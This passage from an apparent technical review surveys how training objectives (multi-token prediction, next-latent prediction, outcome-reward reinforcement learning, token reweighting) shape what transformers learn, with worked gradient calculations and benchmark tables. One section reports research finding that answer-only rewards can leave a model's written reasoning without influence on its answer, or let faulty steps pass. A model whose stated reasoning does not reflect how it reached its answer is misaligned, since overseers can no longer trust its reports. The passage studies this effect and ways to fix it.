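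The networks also differed internally. On graphs with five arms of five nodes, an eight-layer transformer with ordinary training got 97% of its training paths right but only 20% of new ones. At the first step, it attended mainly to the start node, in its last two layers. When trained to predict three tokens at each position, the same transformer got every new path right and attended mainly to the target node, in layers 3 and 4. Attention maps alone would be weak evidence, but together with the perfect score on new graphs they suggest that the objective changed the mechanism.

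Multi-token prediction also did better in most settings on the branching tree mentioned earlier, which has no shortcut, so weakening the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. In the tree, choices near the target take fewer look-ups than choices near the start, and these easier problems may be why ordinary training can learn the task at all. The results for small models and small datasets are the most informative, because a large model with enough data might memorise every possible tree.

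Two other puzzles gave very different gains. In 3-SAT, the model sets seven variables to true or false so that all 45 clauses hold. Each clause involves three variables and fails for one of their eight combinations, so a random setting satisfies 45 random clauses about once in 400 attempts. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target.

| Tokens predicted at each position | 3-SAT | Countdown |
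|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 69.5% | 63.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% | 62.8% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 64.9% |

The small gain on Countdown may be due more to the set-up than to the puzzle. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a larger gain on Countdown with different data and settings, from 33.1% with ordinary training to 57.3% with predicting eight extra tokens. For both puzzles, we know only the scores, not which mechanisms produced them.

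### Why the extra target helps

The proof in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* covers a very small case, with two arms of three nodes. The input lists four edges, followed by the target and the start:

```
3 7 | 6 0 | 7 2 | 3 6 | 0 3
```

The answer is 3, 6, 0, and the hard part is finding 6. A two-layer transformer can work back from the target. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it, so the last position gets 0, the target, and the position of the 0 in the edge 6→0 gets 6. In the second layer, the last position matches its 0 to the 0 in that edge and reads the 6 stored there. This is close to an induction head, except that it returns the token before the match instead of the one after it.

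The first layer therefore has to learn to attend to the preceding position. The second head's target is 0, which always comes just before the last position. In the proof's simplified transformer, this head reads the first layer's output directly, so its gradient doesn't pass through the untrained second layer. This gradient strengthens attention to the preceding position from the first step. After the first layer has learned this, the second layer only has to learn to match identical nodes.

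With ordinary training, the first layer gets its gradient through the second, which at the start spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. The only target at this step is now 6, which never stands just before the last position, because the graph's target node is there. Up to a common factor, the push on attention to the preceding position is

$$\frac{1}{648}-\frac{1}{100}\approx -0.0085,$$

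and the push on attention to a position two to eight places back is

$$\frac{1}{648}+\frac{1}{400}\approx 0.0040.$$

The first step of gradient descent therefore leads away from the solution. This calculation covers only the start of training, so it doesn't rule out a later recovery.

The proof for multi-token prediction has limits too. It assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that the first layer's attention depends only on distance. In an ordinary transformer, every prediction head reads the output of the top layer, so the gradients don't separate as cleanly. The solution is also incomplete, because once 6 is in place, the first head predicts 6 again instead of 0. The loss on this easy step grows as the weights grow, but its gradient shrinks towards zero because attention has become too sharp to change.

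The training objective in all these experiments is still an average over tokens. Changing the targets was enough to make the path-star task learnable, so averaging alone cannot explain why next-token training fails on it.

### Predicting the next internal state

Next-latent prediction adds a target inside the network. Let $h_i$ be the vector that the last layer produces at token $i$. A small auxiliary network $f$ receives $h_i$ and the true next token and predicts $h_{i+1}$. The loss becomes

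$$L = L_{\text{tokens}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[d\big(f(h_i,t_{i+1}),\,h_{i+1}\big)\big] + \lambda_2 L_{\text{match}},$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two vectors. The last term penalises differences between the token probabilities that follow from the predicted vector and from the true one. The transformer doesn't need $f$ after training.

The auxiliary network $f$ has no attention. When a transformer has read 90 in the path-star task, it can look up 16 in the list of edges, but $f$ has only the vector from the previous position and the token 90. To make the next vector predictable, the transformer must therefore gather the relevant information in advance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proves that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, each vector contains everything in the preceding text that matters for predicting the rest. Ordinary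 training doesn't guarantee this, because the transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens later.

With 200,000 training graphs, next-latent prediction solved nearly all new path-star problems with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five, and seven arms of seven. Multi-token prediction failed on at least one of the three sizes. On Countdown, next-latent prediction reached 54.8% when predicting one step ahead, compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction with one extra token. With eight steps, the gap narrowed to 58.7% against 57.3%.

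The researchers also trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan, given as lists of turns, to see how well they learned the street map. They measured compactness in two ways. The first was how often a model gave the same continuation after two different routes to the same junction, with the same destination. A model that tracks only its position on the map would always do so. The second was the effective number of dimensions that the internal vectors occupy. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of these vectors and $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, this number is

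$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

It is $r$ if the vectors vary equally in $r$ directions, and lower if a few of those directions dominate.

| Training objective | Legal next turns | Same continuation from the same place | Effective dimensions | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 65% | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several tokens | 100% | 64% | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 71% | 52.7 | 95% |

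All of these models predicted the next turn perfectly, so accuracy on that task could not distinguish them. For the last column, the researchers replaced three quarters of a model's turns with random legal ones, which takes it onto routes unlike those in training. Predicting several tokens made the vectors much more compact but did not make the continuations more consistent, so compact vectors do not guarantee a coherent map. Next-latent prediction improved both, but 71% is still far below the true map's 100%.

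In one experiment, a two-layer transformer's auxiliary network learned a mechanism that works far beyond the training length. The task was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and the training sequences had 12 steps. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the auxiliary network, which updates one vector step by step, stayed above 95% accuracy on sequences of 36 steps when it ran on its own.

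The gains on ordinary text were small. In 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, but it also raised the per-token loss by about 0.03 nats. Multi-token prediction did not raise the average accuracy.

### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study why this can work quickly where next-token training alone has failed. They trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A share $p$ of the training answers gave the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final parity. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, the long answer is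 1 1 0 1 1 and the short answer is 1.

The transformers learned to write correct worked-out answers, in which each step needs only the previous one and a new bit. They never learned to produce the bare answer in one step and could only guess it. Through next-token training, they also learned to reproduce the training data's mix of worked-out and bare answers. A share $p$ of their sampled answers were worked out, and the total accuracy was $p + (1-p)/2$.

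Accuracy was lower when the model always chose its most probable token. A worked-out answer begins with the first input bit, and a bare answer matches that bit half of the time by chance. The first bit therefore has a probability of $(1+p)/2$, and the model writes it. The probability that the answer then continues is

$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is more than a half only if $p$ is above 1/3. With $p = 0.25$ it is 40%, so the model stops after one token and is right half of the time. The transformers behaved this way even after nearly 13 million examples. They had a correct method but did not use it.

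In the simplest form of reinforcement learning that Tsilivis and colleagues consider, the model trains only on its own correct answers. Suppose it writes 1,000 answers at $p = 0.25$.

| Kind of answer | Written | Correct | Share of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out | 250 | 250 | 40% |
| Bare | 750 | 375 | 60% |

Training on the 625 correct answers raises the share of worked-out answers to 40%. This is above 1/3, so the model now writes out the steps even when it always chooses the most probable token. In general, each round changes the share from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, which doubles the odds of a worked-out answer. A share that starts at 1% passes 1/3 after six rounds.

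Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model made of linear predictors, the amount of training needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits, unless worked-out answers are exponentially rare. They assume the training data contain correct worked-out answers. Training with rewards then reinforces one of two ways of answering that the model has already learned from next-token training.

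The same calculation applies to other heuristics. If the approximate method gives a correct answer with probability $a$, each round multiplies the odds of the exact method by $1/a$. With $a = 0.95$, doubling the odds takes about 14 rounds instead of one. But if an answer has 20 digits and the heuristic gets each one right independently with 95% probability, it gets only 36% of whole answers right, and the odds rise 2.8-fold per round. A reward for the whole answer can therefore favour an exact mechanism quite strongly, provided the model already uses it some of the time.

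Multiplication experiments support this condition. When a quarter of the training examples included worked-out solutions, GPT-2 models got almost no products of two five-digit numbers right before reinforcement learning, but improved rapidly during it. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples included worked-out solutions, the models never learned the written method, and rewards could not help.

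Tsilivis and colleagues also trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on school mathematics problems, where 5% of the solutions included written steps. With reinforcement learning, it soon matched a model whose training solutions all included steps. It then improved further and wrote solutions in a style unlike the training solutions, probably by drawing on what it had learned before the experiment.

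Rewards in the parity task did not teach the model to answer correctly without writing out the steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a transformer can learn to do this if training first includes the intermediate results and then removes them in stages, much as in Deng and colleagues' method for multiplication. For the parity of eight bits, the intermediate results are four parities of pairs, then two parities of four bits each. Each stage trains one more layer and hides the results that earlier layers now compute, so eight bits take three stages. The network in the proof gets a lot of help, including a built-in function for combining two bits and an attention mask that follows the levels of the calculation.

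### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

A reward for the final answer trains the written reasoning only if the reasoning affects the answer. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, prove this by splitting the gradient into two parts. One part changes the answer that follows a given piece of reasoning. The other changes the reasoning $\tau$ itself, and equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[Q(C,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid C)\big],$$

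where $C$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid C)$ is the probability of writing $\tau$, and $Q(C,\tau)$ is the average reward after writing it. If the model answers directly from the prompt, $Q$ is the same for every $\tau$. The expression is then zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and raising some must lower others.

If a model gets 90% of its answers right whatever it writes first, careful steps and nonsense both receive an average reward of 0.9, so the reward does not favour either. This resembles gradient starvation, because one way of getting the reward removes the training signal for another. It did not happen in the parity task because answers with worked steps received an average reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for answers without them. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) points out that even when the reasoning does matter,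 checking only the answer can accept faulty steps.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 reasoning tasks. They cut off the model's reasoning after each token in turn, made it answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the difference is close to zero throughout, the answer was already fixed before the reasoning began.

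Reinforcement learning improved accuracy but made the reasoning less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, the reasoning also became less useful to a second model that tried to work out the answer from it. When trained to answer without reasoning, the model did about as well or better on most of the tasks where reasoning had ended up with little influence. The reasoning's importance rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

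Changing the objective could also fix the problem. Adding rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and is sufficient to recover it improved both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same. The change in reward therefore changed how the model reached its answers. A small amount of training on good worked-out solutions before reinforcement learning helped too.

### Weighting tokens unequally

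The most direct way to change the average loss is to give some tokens more weight. In the earlier example, a heuristic was right on 95% of tokens and an exact feature was right on all of them. If each exception counted 19 times, the exceptions would have the same total weight as the ordinary tokens. At the start of training, the heuristic would then get no push, while the exact feature would still get a strong one. But this requires knowing which tokens are exceptions.

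*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) shows that, in fine-tuning, a positive weight on a single token can make its direct push on the model's scores larger or smaller but cannot reverse it. When tokens share parameters, however, changing the weights can change which tokens' updates dominate, so reweighting could still change the mechanism the model learns.

Recent controlled tests come mainly from reinforcement learning, where all tokens of an answer usually share the same credit. *TIDE* (2026) keeps the training procedure fixed and changes only how the weight on each token is chosen. Random weights and weights based on position did no better than equal ones. Weights based on the model's uncertainty about each token and weights based on a distance between probability distributions each gave part of the gain, and combining the two gave the largest gain. The benefit therefore depends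 on which tokens get more weight.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) weights tokens by how widely one layer spreads its attention. Favouring tokens with narrow attention early in training and tokens with broad attention later raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on four tests from 34.4 to 37.2. Favouring tokens with narrow attention throughout gave 34.3. The advantage over equal weights held up on average across several random seeds. These experiments don't test whether the better-scoring models use different mechanisms.

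Training only on selected tokens can also give poor results. As a baseline for their own method, Shen and colleagues trained two models to predict only words that require some reasoning from the context. Both models' scores fell on all ten benchmarks. The models had already learned to follow instructions, and further training on raw text can damage that ability, so the token selection may not have caused the drop. Training the same models on every word of the same texts would separate the two effects.
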